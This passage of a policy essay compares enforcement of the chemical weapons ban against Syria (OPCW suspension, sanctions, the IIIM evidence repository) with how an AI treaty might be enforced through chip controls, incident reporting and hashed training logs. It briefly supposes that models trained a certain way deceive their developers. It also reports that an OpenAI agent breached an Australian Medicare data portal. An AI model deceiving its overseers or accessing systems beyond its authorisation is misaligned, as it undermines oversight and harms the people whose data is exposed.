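One argument for restoring the rights early is that the government that had used the weapons was gone, and its successor was opening sites and handing over files. If Syria had remained suspended until inspectors had closed the last issue, the penalty might have lasted for years after the behaviour that caused it had ended, and the new authorities would have received nothing for cooperating. France, which had led the campaign for suspension, now belonged to a Syrian-led task force of eight countries working to clear up the old programme.

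The treaty's wording also supports this view. Article XII allows a suspension to last until a state "undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations", which can mean starting the work in earnest without having finished it. On this reading, the Conference set a stricter condition in 2021 than the treaty required, then moved back towards the treaty in 2025.

Against that, the members had published a clear condition and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. The phrase "any progress made" could describe almost anything. Syria also got its votes back before inspectors had confirmed that any of the new finds had been destroyed. Earlier in 2026, under the new government, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW. The army opened an investigation, which the OPCW recorded as still under way in May. Nothing in the report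 shows that the government was to blame, but the disappearance is awkward to leave unresolved, given that Assad's forces had dropped chlorine cylinders on towns.

Politics probably influenced the timing as well. The decision came a day after President Trump said he would remove Syria from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, as i24NEWS noted in *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Western governments were bringing Syria back into many institutions at once, and it would have been odd for the OPCW alone to refuse. A future violator with powerful friends might benefit from similar goodwill without having changed its government. The clause that rules out a precedent gives limited protection, because diplomats could still cite Syria's case.

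On balance, the reward seems justified. Syria's duties remained in force, inspectors kept their access, and its one vote gave it little power to obstruct them. If cooperation stopped, members could start the procedure again, although that would take months. Britain took a similar view in September, saying that Syria's progress deserved recognition and had to lead to complete and verified destruction (UK government, *Chemical weapons have no place in Syria or anywhere in the world*, 2026).

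The weaker part of the decision is that it set no new condition to replace the old one. The members could have restored the rights in stages. For example, Syria might have regained its vote once inspectors had free access to the suspected sites, and the right to hold office once it had resolved the most serious issues. This would have rewarded the new government immediately while keeping an incentive to finish the remaining work.

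### Suspension from an AI body

No international AI body yet has binding rules and members it could suspend. How much a suspended member would lose depends on what the body had given its members.

Losing only its vote would do a state little harm. If the United States or China broke a limit on training runs and lost its vote in a large assembly, it could keep training models. The loss would matter more in a body that regularly revised its limits, because the remaining members could tighten them without the suspended state's vote. But a government that already ignores the current limit is unlikely to worry much about a stricter one.

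Voting rules would also need more care in a small body. Syria voted on its own suspension, but its vote made no difference among the 102 cast. In a body with ten members, all voting, a two-thirds majority is seven votes, so an accused state that is allowed to vote needs only three allies to block its suspension. If it is not allowed to vote, the threshold falls to six of nine, and it needs four allies. In an agreement between the United States and China alone, a two-thirds rule would give each of them a veto. Excluding the accused would let either suspend the other at will, so this kind of penalty requires an agreement with more members.

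Losing access to AI chips would hurt a state far more than losing its votes, because a state that could not buy new chips would fall further behind with each generation. The CWC offers a rough parallel. In November 2023, two and a half years after the suspension, the Conference adopted a decision, proposed by 48 countries, on restricting transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023). An AI treaty could avoid that delay by allowing a single decision to suspend a state's votes and limit chip sales to it.

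However, the threat of losing access to advanced chips would carry less weight with China, because the United States already restricts its purchases. The treaty would first have to open up the trade, which would be a large concession for the United States to make to a rival. It would also be hard to find anyone to impose the penalty on the United States. American companies design many of the leading chips but depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off a country they rely on for their defence.

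Shared models could be another benefit of membership. If the AI body ran an advanced model on its own computers and let members use it for medicine or science, it could end a suspended member's access within minutes. To keep that option, the body would have to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to itself, since anyone with a copy can go on using the model. The penalty would most affect countries without advanced models of their own, but the two countries most likely to cause serious trouble already have many.

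Withholding safety information from a suspended member might harm everyone. Suppose researchers in one country discover that a common training method makes models deceive their developers. If the AI body doesn't tell the suspended member, that member may keep using the method, and an accident there could harm people elsewhere. It would be safer to separate urgent warnings, which every state should receive, from research that mainly helps a country build better systems. The OPCW drew a similar line when it took away Syria's votes but left its safety-related duties in place.

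A heavier penalty gives a suspended state more reason to leave a treaty. The CWC allows a member to withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Syria never withdrew and had little reason to. The suspension did it little harm, and leaving would not have ended inspections, because Resolution 2118 imposed them separately from the treaty. The United States or China could veto any such resolution, so leaving a treaty might end inspections for them.

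A state that is penalized can quickly leave the organization, as North Korea did in 1994. That June, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, suspended most technical assistance to the country because it was obstructing inspections. Within days North Korea gave up its membership and said it no longer had to let inspectors do their work.

An AI treaty could reduce this risk by making states lose more by withdrawing than by being suspended. Members could agree in advance to stop selling chips to any state that withdrew, but to keep selling some to a suspended state that still admitted inspectors. They could also make inspection a condition of each sale, binding the buyer for as long as it had the chips, even if it left the treaty. A government could still refuse inspectors, but it would then be breaking its purchase contracts, and its suppliers would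 have grounds to stop deliveries and maintenance without waiting for a vote. This would work only for chips bought from other members, so a state that made its own would lose much less by leaving.

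## Sanctions by groups of states

The Syrian government lost a little influence when it lost its votes at the OPCW, but this did not penalize the people who had made the weapons. Western governments targeted those people separately through coalition sanctions, which are asset freezes, travel bans or trade limits that a group of states imposes without a Security Council mandate. Russia could not veto these measures because each government was using its own law to control its own banks, borders and companies.

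### The US listing of April 2017

On 24 April 2017, twenty days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the US Treasury sanctioned 271 employees of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center (SSRC), the government agency that developed and produced the country's chemical weapons. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, accused them of giving the Syrian government material, financial or technological support. The Treasury acted under an executive order that President Obama had signed in August 2011 (*OFAC Sanctions 271 Employees of Syria’s Scientific Studies and Research Center*, 2017), so it did not need a new law.

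The listing froze any property the 271 had in the United States or held by Americans, and barred Americans everywhere from doing business with them. It more than doubled the number of people and organisations under US sanctions on Syria, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Uses New Approach in Syria Sanctions Action* (2017). Two months earlier, Russia and China had vetoed a UN draft with 21 names on it. That draft would have bound every country, including Syria's allies, whereas the Treasury's list directly bound only Americans. The list still had some effect abroad, because many foreign banks avoid anyone on a US list for fear of losing access to dollars.

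The Treasury also acted before the JIM had reached a finding on Khan Shaykhun. In January 2017 the Obama administration had sanctioned Syrian officials and organisations after the JIM attributed three chlorine attacks to the government. In April the Trump administration relied on its own assessment, and the JIM reached the same conclusion six months later. A government that imposes sanctions alone can move faster than international investigators, but other countries have to rely on its account of the facts.

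Listing so many ordinary employees was unusual. According to Steptoe, earlier administrations had mostly sanctioned an agency and its leaders, while this one argued that the SSRC's staff were highly educated and likely to travel and use foreign banks. Scientific American's *U.S. Penalizes Syrian Weapons Scientists after Sarin Attack* (2017) quotes two weapons specialists who were doubtful. John Gilbert, a former head of chemical and biological inspections at the US Defense Department, did not expect anyone to resign, "even if they were allowed to". Dan Kaszeta, a former US Army chemical officer, thought the list did little beyond showing Assad that Washington knew who worked at the SSRC.

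Being on the sanctions list probably mattered little to staff of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center (SSRC) who meant to spend their lives in Damascus. Young chemists who hoped to work abroad had more to lose, so the list may have made the SSRC a less attractive employer, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### The French-led partnership

Gilbert thought sanctions would be more likely to change behaviour if many countries supported them, and France tried to organise that support. On 23 January 2018, two months after the JIM closed, about 25 countries met in Paris to launch the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons, as Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *New Group Challenges CW ‘Impunity’*, reported. Most were Western, but the list of partners in Global Issues' *Strengthening Ban on Chemical Weapons* (2018) also includes Ivory Coast, Kuwait,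 Morocco, Peru, Senegal and Tunisia. In a declaration of principles, the members pledged to:

- collect and preserve information about those responsible for spreading or using chemical weapons;
- share it with one another and with international organisations;
- use their own sanctions procedures against the people, organisations and governments involved;
- publish the names of those under sanctions;
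- help one another build the legal and practical means to hold perpetrators to account;
- support common positions at the OPCW and the UN.

The Partnership cannot impose sanctions itself. Its pledges are political, so a member that never sanctions anyone breaks no law. It is useful mainly because members can share the work of identifying people to sanction. A small country may have no intelligence service able to identify a Syrian weapons chemist, but it can add a name that France has published to its own sanctions list.

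By April 2020 the Partnership had forty member states plus the European Union, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons*. Three months later France proposed the 90-day deadline for Syria at the OPCW on behalf of 40 states. Many states probably belonged to both groups, and the pledge to support common positions may have hurt Assad's government more than the pledges on sanctions did. The Partnership continued after that government fell, and in March 2026 its members issued a joint statement welcoming the IIT's report on Kafr Zeita (French Foreign Ministry).

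### The EU's chemical weapons list

The European Union already had sanctions on Syria. On 15 October 2018 it added a separate set for chemical weapons, which can apply to anyone of any nationality. The rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544* (2018). EU ministers can list people and organisations that:

- make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or prepare to use them;
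- provide financial, technical or material support for any of this;
- assist, encourage or induce others to do it;
- are associated with someone in the other groups.

People on the list may not enter the EU. Banks must freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, and nobody in the EU may make money available to them. The criteria for listing are broad, particularly the one on association, and do not require a criminal conviction or an OPCW finding. But ministers must publish their reasons for each listing, and must review the listing if the person or organisation submits observations or if substantial new evidence emerges.

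The EU's governments must agree unanimously to add a name to the sanctions list or remove one, but exceptions are easier to make. For example, a country that wants to admit a listed person for disarmament talks notifies the others and may go ahead unless one of them objects within two working days. If one does object, a qualified majority (a weighted majority of governments) can still approve the visit.

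The EU made its first listings on 21 January 2019, three months after the rules took effect. They covered the SSRC, five Syrian officials involved in its work, and four members of Russia's military intelligence service, listed over the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The EU had already sanctioned the SSRC under its Syria rules, so the second listing added little to the pressure on it. The table shows how the list grew, based on EU announcements in Wired-Gov's *Chemical weapons*, IEU Monitoring (2023), Kyriacou's *Chemical weapons*, and The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031* (2026).

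| Date | People | Organisations | Rules expire | Listings expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 9 | 1 | October 2019 | October 2019 |
| October 2023 | 25 | 3 | October 2026 | October 2024 |
| October 2025 | 25 | 6 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| October 2026 | 31 | 6 | October 2031 | October 2027 |

All six people added between the last two dates are Russians. The EU encourages other countries to adopt similar measures. Nine European states outside the EU, including Norway and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the October 2026 renewal (The Brussels Times' *Nine nations pledge alignment with EU's extended chemical weapons sanctions* (2026)).

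### The law on countermeasures

Assad's forces dropped chemical weapons on people in Syria, so neither France nor the United States was the victim. Lawyers disagree about how far a state that was not itself the victim may go in punishing the state responsible.

Any state may take steps that are unfriendly but lawful, such as refusing a visa or declining to trade where no treaty requires it. These steps, called retorsion, need no justification. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, such as confiscating another country's central bank reserves, but is lawful as a response to that country's own breach. The direct victim of a breach may take countermeasures. Lawyers disagree about whether other states may also take them when the violator has broken a duty it owes to all states (*erga omnes*) or to all members of a treaty (*erga omnes partes*). The ban on chemical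 weapons is a duty of this kind, so every CWC member has a legal interest in a violation.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on the responsibility of states. Article 54 preserves the right of states that are not direct victims to take "lawful measures", without specifying which measures are lawful. The book chapter *Third-party countermeasures* attributes this compromise mainly to strong opposition from a few influential states. According to Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024), the Commission had found only six relevant cases and called the practice "limited and rather embryonic".

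Lim and Martínez Mitchell argue in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations* that the present rules do not exclude collective countermeasures by coalitions, including sanctions without UN authority. There is a good practical reason to hope they are right. A government that gasses its own citizens may have no foreign victim, and if the Security Council is blocked and no other state is allowed to respond, there is very little to enforce the ban.

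A customary rule requires both repeated behaviour and a belief among states that the law permits it. In *Third-Party Countermeasures*, Hofer (2025) finds sanctions practice too ambiguous to establish that belief, and wants evidence that states think they may adopt otherwise unlawful sanctions on behalf of others. She illustrates the uncertainty with the debate over confiscating Russian state assets after the invasion of Ukraine, when the EU considered taking the central bank's reserves but chose another approach. Sceptics also worry that a powerful state could abuse such a rule by declaring a rival in breach and then punishing it.

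The sceptics seem to describe current law more accurately. Lim and Martínez Mitchell themselves observe that developing and non-Western states largely did not join the sanctions on Russia, even though many condemned the invasion. That makes it harder to claim a general custom. In 2024, Chatham House also found insufficient evidence for such a right, though it saw support growing.

For most of the measures against Syria, however, the answer makes little difference. A travel ban is ordinary retorsion. Freezing a private person's bank account mainly raises questions about that person's rights, which is partly why the EU must give reasons for doing so. The freeze on the SSRC's assets is easier to challenge because the SSRC is part of the Syrian state. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by specifying in the treaty what members may do to a violator. Refusing to sell chips is usually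 lawful anyway, unless a trade agreement forbids it, and such agreements commonly make exceptions for national security.

### Limits of the sanctions

An asset freeze works only on assets within reach of the countries imposing it. Few people at a secretive Syrian weapons agency are likely to have had savings in New York or Paris, and a travel ban means little to someone whose own government would not let them leave. Gilbert also pointed out that Syria or its allies could compensate the staff for any losses. The allies' support for the government went far beyond such compensation, and no Western sanction on a chemist could outweigh it. Iran provided credit and oil, and from 2015 Russia's air force fought on the government's side.

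Western governments also imposed broader sanctions on Syria's banks, oil and trade, which affected the whole economy. These disrupted the money that relatives abroad sent home, so they harmed many people who had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The sanctions lists for chemical weapons largely spared the population but put correspondingly little pressure on the government.

The EU's unanimity rule has the same weakness as the JIM's one-year mandate. Listings lapse every October unless all 27 governments agree to renew them, so any one of them could end the listings, whereas five countries could have ended the JIM. Yet the EU has renewed its list every year, while the JIM lasted barely two years, because Russia was Assad's military ally and no EU government was. A group can still act when every member has a veto, as long as the accused and its protectors are not members.

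In 2025, after Assad fell, the EU lifted its economic sanctions on Syria but kept those on people linked to his government, along with restrictions on arms and on technology with military uses. In the middle of that year, President Trump ended the US sanctions programme on Syria and revoked several executive orders, including the one behind the 2017 listings, but kept sanctions on Assad and his associates. The EU's chemical weapons list continued separately, and ministers renewed it ten months after the government fell. That was sensible, because people who helped to make sarin in 2017 are still responsible for it under a new president. The separate list also let the EU help Syria to rebuild while holding individuals to account.

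### Control of AI chips

For AI, the closest counterpart to these sanctions is control over the sale of chips and the machines that make them. Such controls could be much stronger than the sanctions on Syria, which could produce sarin without access to American banks. Training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of chips, and a few companies in a few countries control the supply of the best ones. If those countries acted together, they could slow down an outsider even if it never agreed to comply.

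Chinese data centres give some idea of the effect. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite pictures to count the cooling units on its buildings, worked out how much power the equipment inside could draw, and combined this with figures on Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were running there, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a common unit.

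The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China. The world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times its computing capacity. The estimate for the Chinese site is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would have about eight times the capacity. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to US export controls.

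Comparing two sites could mislead if China had many more of them, but company-wide figures show a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling memory would not be enough to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but still have only about a ninth of its output. The larger obstacle would then be the performance of Huawei's chips, which depends on manufacturing technology. Controls on chipmaking machines may therefore matter more in the long run than controls on finished parts, and enough machines to equip a factory are also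 harder to smuggle than memory chips.

### How the leverage wears away

Controls also give the target a reason to find substitutes. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, and said that the newer Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). In a two-hour sample, the system typically began its answer in about 0.28 seconds and produced roughly 138 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, although most of the input had been stored from earlier requests, which makes the work easier. Other companies can now use the code freely, so they can move away from Nvidia without repeating DeepSeek's work.

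This evidence is about inference, the running of a finished model, and does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's in the largest training runs. An agreement that limited training could therefore still rely on chip controls for some years. But the distinction between training and inference is becoming less useful, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, and that is mostly inference.

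Huawei cannot yet supply everyone who might want its chips. In September it shelved plans to sell them around the world because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). By December its cloud business was offering computing on the Ascend 950 overseas, according to a TechNode headline, so foreign customers may be able to rent access to chips they cannot buy. For now, a smaller country that lost access to American chips would struggle to replace them. If China joined the coalition, such a country would have almost no other supplier. The case for restraining outsiders through the supply chain is therefore strong when the United States and China are both inside the agreement, and much weaker when one of them is the violator.

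### Controls already in use

The United States imposed its chip controls to stay ahead of China, before there was any AI agreement to enforce, so it has less left to threaten.

Chinese companies can use advanced chips in foreign data centres without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the site in Inner Mongolia. Cutting off this access would be a very good sanction, because the chips' owner can do it in minutes, whereas chips already delivered keep working. But in November 2026, Washington and American AI companies moved simultaneously against rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' output to train Chinese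 ones (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). If those measures succeed, the United States will have used this sanction to compete with China and will have much less left to threaten in response to a breach.

The SSRC's double listing was a small case of the same thing. The EU could not freeze its assets a second time.

An agreement that reopened the chip trade could give China a great deal to lose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The think tank uses the figure to argue against such sales, but it also shows how much an agreement could offer China and how much risk the United States would take. Renting the chips out, or delivering them in small batches, would preserve more leverage than one large sale.

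The other difficulty is that sanctions can look self-interested. Russia described the campaign against Assad as an attempt at regime change, even though Western companies had nothing to gain commercially from sanctions on Syrian weapons chemists. American companies, by contrast, would profit directly from a weaker Chinese AI industry. Even if China had broken an agreement, its government could present new chip controls as another attempt to hold back its AI industry, and other countries might believe it.

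The EU's chemical weapons rules suggest a partial remedy. They apply to anyone who meets published criteria, and they are separate from the EU's policy towards any one country. An AI coalition could likewise keep its penalties for violations apart from controls meant to preserve a lead in AI, act only on findings by independent investigators, and state the conditions for lifting each penalty. The coalition would be more convincing still if it at some point punished a company from one of its own members.

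Sanctions on individuals might also work better than they did in Syria. Leading AI researchers and executives often travel, invest abroad and have worked in several countries, so a travel ban and asset freeze would affect them more than it did the SSRC's staff. But listing ordinary researchers would make it harder for them to share safety findings with colleagues abroad, and would punish people who may not know how their work is being used. It would be better to list only those who ordered or knowingly concealed a forbidden training run.

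### Sanctioning the United States

The United States holds most of this leverage, so it is unclear who could use it if the United States were the violator. Even if Taiwan and the Netherlands cut off the chips and machines that American companies need, the effect would be slow, because existing chips would keep running. The United States has the largest AI data centre in the world and could finish a forbidden training run long before a shortage affected it.

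China also has some economic leverage over the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need, and that autumn the two governments each agreed to suspend some of their export controls. So the United States does respond to economic pressure from a large enough rival. But if China restricted rare earths to enforce an AI agreement, the United States would likewise have reason to doubt its motive, since China had already used them in a trade dispute before any such agreement existed.

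Europe might do better to act against American companies than against the US government. The companies earn a great deal from European customers, and the EU can fine them or restrict their services without US cooperation. This could deter a company that was breaking an agreement for profit. It would be a much weaker deterrent if the US government had itself ordered the training run, because the government could cover the company's losses. Gilbert suggested that Syria or its allies might do the same for the SSRC's chemists.

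## Collecting evidence for later trials

A government can sanction a Syrian weapons chemist on the strength of its own intelligence, but he can be imprisoned only if a prosecutor proves what he did. The chance to try him may come many years later, when he crosses a border or his government falls, and by then witnesses may have died and files may have burned. In 2016 no international court could try the crimes in Syria, because the country had never joined the International Criminal Court and Russia and China had vetoed a referral. The UN General Assembly therefore set up an evidence repository in Geneva, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which collects and preserves evidence for later trials but cannot itself prosecute.

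### Resolution 71/248

The UN General Assembly created the IIIM on 21 December 2016 through Resolution 71/248, *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution* (2016). The resolution passed by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents, according to *UN votes to set up panel to prepare Syria war crimes cases*.

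The UN General Assembly told the IIIM to collect, preserve and analyse evidence of serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011, and to prepare files for courts that have, or "may in the future have", jurisdiction over them. The IIIM could therefore start building cases before anyone knew where the trials would take place. Its mandate covers every side in the war and, unlike the JIM's, has no end date.

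The Assembly can only make recommendations to states, but the UN Charter also lets it set up subsidiary bodies. It could have the Secretary-General hire investigators, and it could ask other UN bodies to share their files with the investigators, but it could only call on states to cooperate. The IIIM cannot summon a witness, search a building or arrest anyone, and it had no access to Syria while Assad ruled.

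Russia argued in a note to the Secretary-General in February 2017 that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. In Russia's view, analysing evidence and preparing case files are a prosecutor's work, and the Assembly cannot give a subsidiary body powers it lacks itself. Russia also cited Article 12 of the Charter, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it.

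Supporters could reply that the IIIM exercises no power over anyone. A case file has no legal effect until a prosecutor who already has jurisdiction decides to use it. On Article 12, they could cite the International Court of Justice, which observed in 2004 that the Assembly and the Council increasingly dealt with the same matter in parallel, and accepted the practice. Russia did have a point about the nature of the work, since the IIIM itself now describes its role as "quasi-prosecutorial". But the IIIM lacks the powers to charge and to compel, which are what make a prosecutor dangerous to a suspect, so the supporters had the better case.

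Some of them also expected the IIIM to deter further crimes. Balkees Jarrah, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, said in the organisation's *Syria* that perpetrators now knew someone would be collecting evidence against them. Less than four months later, the Syrian government attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

### From a hard drive to a case file

The IIIM cannot demand evidence, so it has to negotiate for it. The *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026) lists 108 cooperation arrangements with states, UN bodies, international organisations and civil society groups as of January 2026. The OPCW supplies material from the IIT's investigations, most recently on Douma. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) has passed on data and documents since 2019. Defectors and other insiders can explain who gave orders to whom, which victims rarely know. Providers keep some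 control over what they hand in, because the IIIM shares nothing without their consent.

Staff then have to record the chain of custody, the history of who has held an item and what they did with it. Catherine Marchi-Uhel, the IIIM's first head, explained the importance of this record and of checks on authenticity in an interview with Wayamo, a foundation that works on international justice. For a hard drive, forensic analysts usually make an exact copy to work on and calculate its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Years later, a court can have the hash recalculated to check whether the contents have changed.

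An intact chain of custody doesn't show whether a picture was genuine when investigators received it. In *Evidence War, An Open Battle in Syria* (al-Adawi, Kur and Bazat, 2026), Bassam al-Ahmad, who runs the group Syrians for Truth and Justice, says that images circulated in the case of a missing family's children turned out to be AI-generated. He also warns that people can forge security service documents. Investigators therefore compare each item with others from independent sources and check where and when it was made.

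The IIIM's analysts combine this material into case files about particular crimes and suspects. They work to the standards of criminal courts, which are stricter than the IIT's. A file on a chemical attack has to link the victims' injuries to an aircraft, and the aircraft to the people who planned the attack or gave the order.

In September 2025 the IIIM was still building a file on the sarin attacks of March and April 2017, including Khan Shaykhun. By February 2026 it had paused the work because it needed Syrian government archives, witnesses inside the country and more material from the OPCW's fact-finding mission, and had decided that its staff could do more good elsewhere. The IIIM was supposed to have a case ready, but it still had none more than eight years after the attacks, even with Assad gone. It had probably done the most urgent work, which was interviewing witnesses who might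 die before a trial, and investigators can still search the archives for orders later.

### Requests and funding

Most of the IIIM's practical value so far has come from answering requests from national prosecutors. A request often includes a suspect's name or a place and date, and the IIIM searches its repository. If it finds something useful, it asks the provider for consent before sending it. It also writes analyses, interviews witnesses, and has sent its own experts to testify. Since Assad fell, prosecutors have increasingly asked for help finding suspects who fled Syria.

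IIIM (2025) counted 437 requests from 16 jurisdictions. The table gives more recent figures from the 2026 report and a May 2026 IIIM announcement.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 544, from 17 jurisdictions | January 2026 |
| Separate investigations and prosecutions behind those requests | 362 | January 2026 |
| Investigations and prosecutions assisted | 269 | May 2026 |
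| Occasions on which it shared material | More than 1,000 | May 2026 |
| Batches of evidence processed | 96 | During 2025 |
| Regular-budget posts | 60, of which 54 filled | January 2026 |
| Estimated funding gap | 7.5 million dollars | For 2026 |

The number of batches is a poor guide to the size of the collection, because a batch can be one witness interview or an entire hard drive. The number of investigations assisted is more informative, though some may never reach court.

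Voluntary contributions first funded the IIIM. PeaceLab's *Justice for Syria Lessons from Innovative Tools for Accountability* (2018) warned that its finances should not depend on politics. Since 2020, the UN's regular budget has included the IIIM. All UN members must contribute to that budget, so Russia became liable for a share of the cost of a body it had voted against. Russia can oppose the funding but can't block it alone, because the General Assembly adopts budgets by a two-thirds majority.

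Regular funding made the IIIM harder to close, but its resources have not grown since 2020. The proposed budget for 2026 was 14.5 per cent below the previous year's and cut 12 posts. The IIIM lost another 18 posts because its trust fund for voluntary contributions ran out in 2024. As a result, it has refused some requests for witness interviews and analysis, limited its searches and taken longer to reply. Opponents who cannot close an evidence repository may still benefit if it has too few staff to search its evidence.

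### Who should keep Syria's evidence

Robert Petit, who now heads the IIIM, went to Damascus within two weeks of Assad's fall. At a single site he saw "mountains of government documentation", and he warned that there was little time to secure it, according to the IIIM's *Inside Bashar Assad’s detention centers, where ‘death was the least bad thing’*. Families looking for missing relatives searched through papers on prison floors, and al-Ahmad says a large part of the evidence disappeared as the government collapsed.

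The new authorities let the IIIM in gradually. It first collected evidence in Syria at Al-Khatib, a former detention centre in Damascus, and has also begun gathering evidence on chemical weapons in the country at a foreign prosecutor's request. In May 2025 the IIIM asked for permission to open a field office. It was still waiting nine months later, but by April 2026 Syria had agreed to let it station one evidence officer in Damascus (IIIM, *General Assembly Briefing on Syria*, 2026). The IIIM has since trained Syrian officials in managing evidence and interviewing witnesses. In August Petit discussed evidence management with Syria's National Commission for Transitional Justice (Ibrahim, *Syria, international mechanism discuss cooperation on evidence, transitional justice*, 2026). A wider cooperation agreement was still under discussion in September, according to the IIIM's *How can we advance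 justice for victims and survivors*.

On 7 June 2026, Syria's Foreign Ministry also called on states and international bodies to share their evidence with Syrian institutions (Ibrahim, 2026, *Syria affirms victims right to truth*). Ahmad Korabi, a lawyer who helped draft the country's constitutional declaration, goes further in the article by al-Adawi and colleagues. He says international bodies and private groups should hand over any documents about missing people, and that a new law should make refusal a crime.

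Korabi has a strong moral argument, because the documents concern Syrian families, some of whom still do not know whether a relative is dead. Syrian courts are also the natural place to try most of the suspects. But as of May 2026, the IIIM had not shared any evidence with Syria. Its terms of reference do not allow it to support cases that could end in a death sentence, which Syrian law still permits. Some witnesses may have agreed to help a court in Germany or France without agreeing to let officials in Damascus see their names. And Syria's present leaders fought in the war, so some of the evidence may concern their men.

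Abdulghany, who heads SNHR, has proposed that the IIIM mediate the transfer of documents to national institutions. That seems sensible, since Syria could keep its original state archives while the IIIM kept verified copies. If a ministry later lost or altered a file, the IIIM could detect this from its copy. For witness statements, the IIIM could ask each person again for consent, which would be slow but fair.

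A more urgent problem is that destroying the remaining chemical weapons could also destroy evidence. Abdulghany argues that teams should therefore document each site and preserve samples first. The OPCW wants to remove dangerous material quickly, while a prosecutor may want it left alone. Good records and samples can satisfy both, but only if somebody plans for them in advance.

### Evidence of a breach of an AI agreement

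The General Assembly could create an evidence repository for AI in the same way, even if both the United States and China voted against it. But such a body would receive much less evidence than the IIIM did. Syrian victims, doctors and activists held a great deal of evidence and could send it abroad without the government's permission. The records of a forbidden training run would mostly be on the computers of the company or government responsible. So a repository, like an attribution team, would need a treaty that obliges members to supply records from the start.

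| Record | What it could help to prove | How it could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | That an owner has more chips than it declared | The owner moves chips or alters the register, though the manufacturer's sales records may survive |
| Training log | When a run took place and how much computing it used | The owner deletes it in minutes, or software does so on a schedule |
| Saved model versions | What the model could do at each stage | The developer overwrites old versions to free storage |
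| Incident report | What an AI system did, and when its developer knew | The developer never writes it, or edits it later |
| Whistleblower testimony | Who ordered the work and who concealed it | The witness forgets details, or stays silent out of fear |

A developer can lose much of this evidence without wanting to hide it. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes, one saved version fills two terabytes. Saving it every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 versions and fill more than 4,000 terabytes, so developers have an ordinary reason to delete most of them. A treaty would have to specify which versions to keep, for example one from each week of training and the finished model.

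Late disclosure makes the problem worse. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the systems involved had kept their logs for only 30 days, the June entries would have been gone before the government knew to ask for them.

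A treaty could require developers to report a serious incident within, say, 72 hours of discovering it, and to stop deleting related records immediately. That would help with honest developers and those who fear being caught. It would do little against a developer that denied discovering the incident, so some records should go to the repository automatically.

Companies would object that their training logs contain trade secrets, and governments would object to exposing military work. Hashes could meet part of these objections. Each day a developer would send the repository only the hashes of its new logs and model versions, which reveal nothing useful about the contents. If investigators later had grounds to examine a log, the developer would have to produce a file with the matching hash. A rewritten log would not match, and a missing file would itself be a breach. A developer could still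 register a false log from the start or leave out a whole data centre, so investigators would also have to compare the records with chip sales, power use and witness accounts.

For the most important logs, the repository could also hold an encrypted copy and divide the key among five custodians, any four of whom could open it. If the United States and China were each one custodian, neither could keep a file closed alone, but the two could do so together. Requiring only three custodians would prevent this, but both governments would probably find that rule harder to accept. The models should stay out of the repository, because a single store of the world's most capable models would be a major target for thieves. The developer could keep them under seal at its own site and register their hashes.

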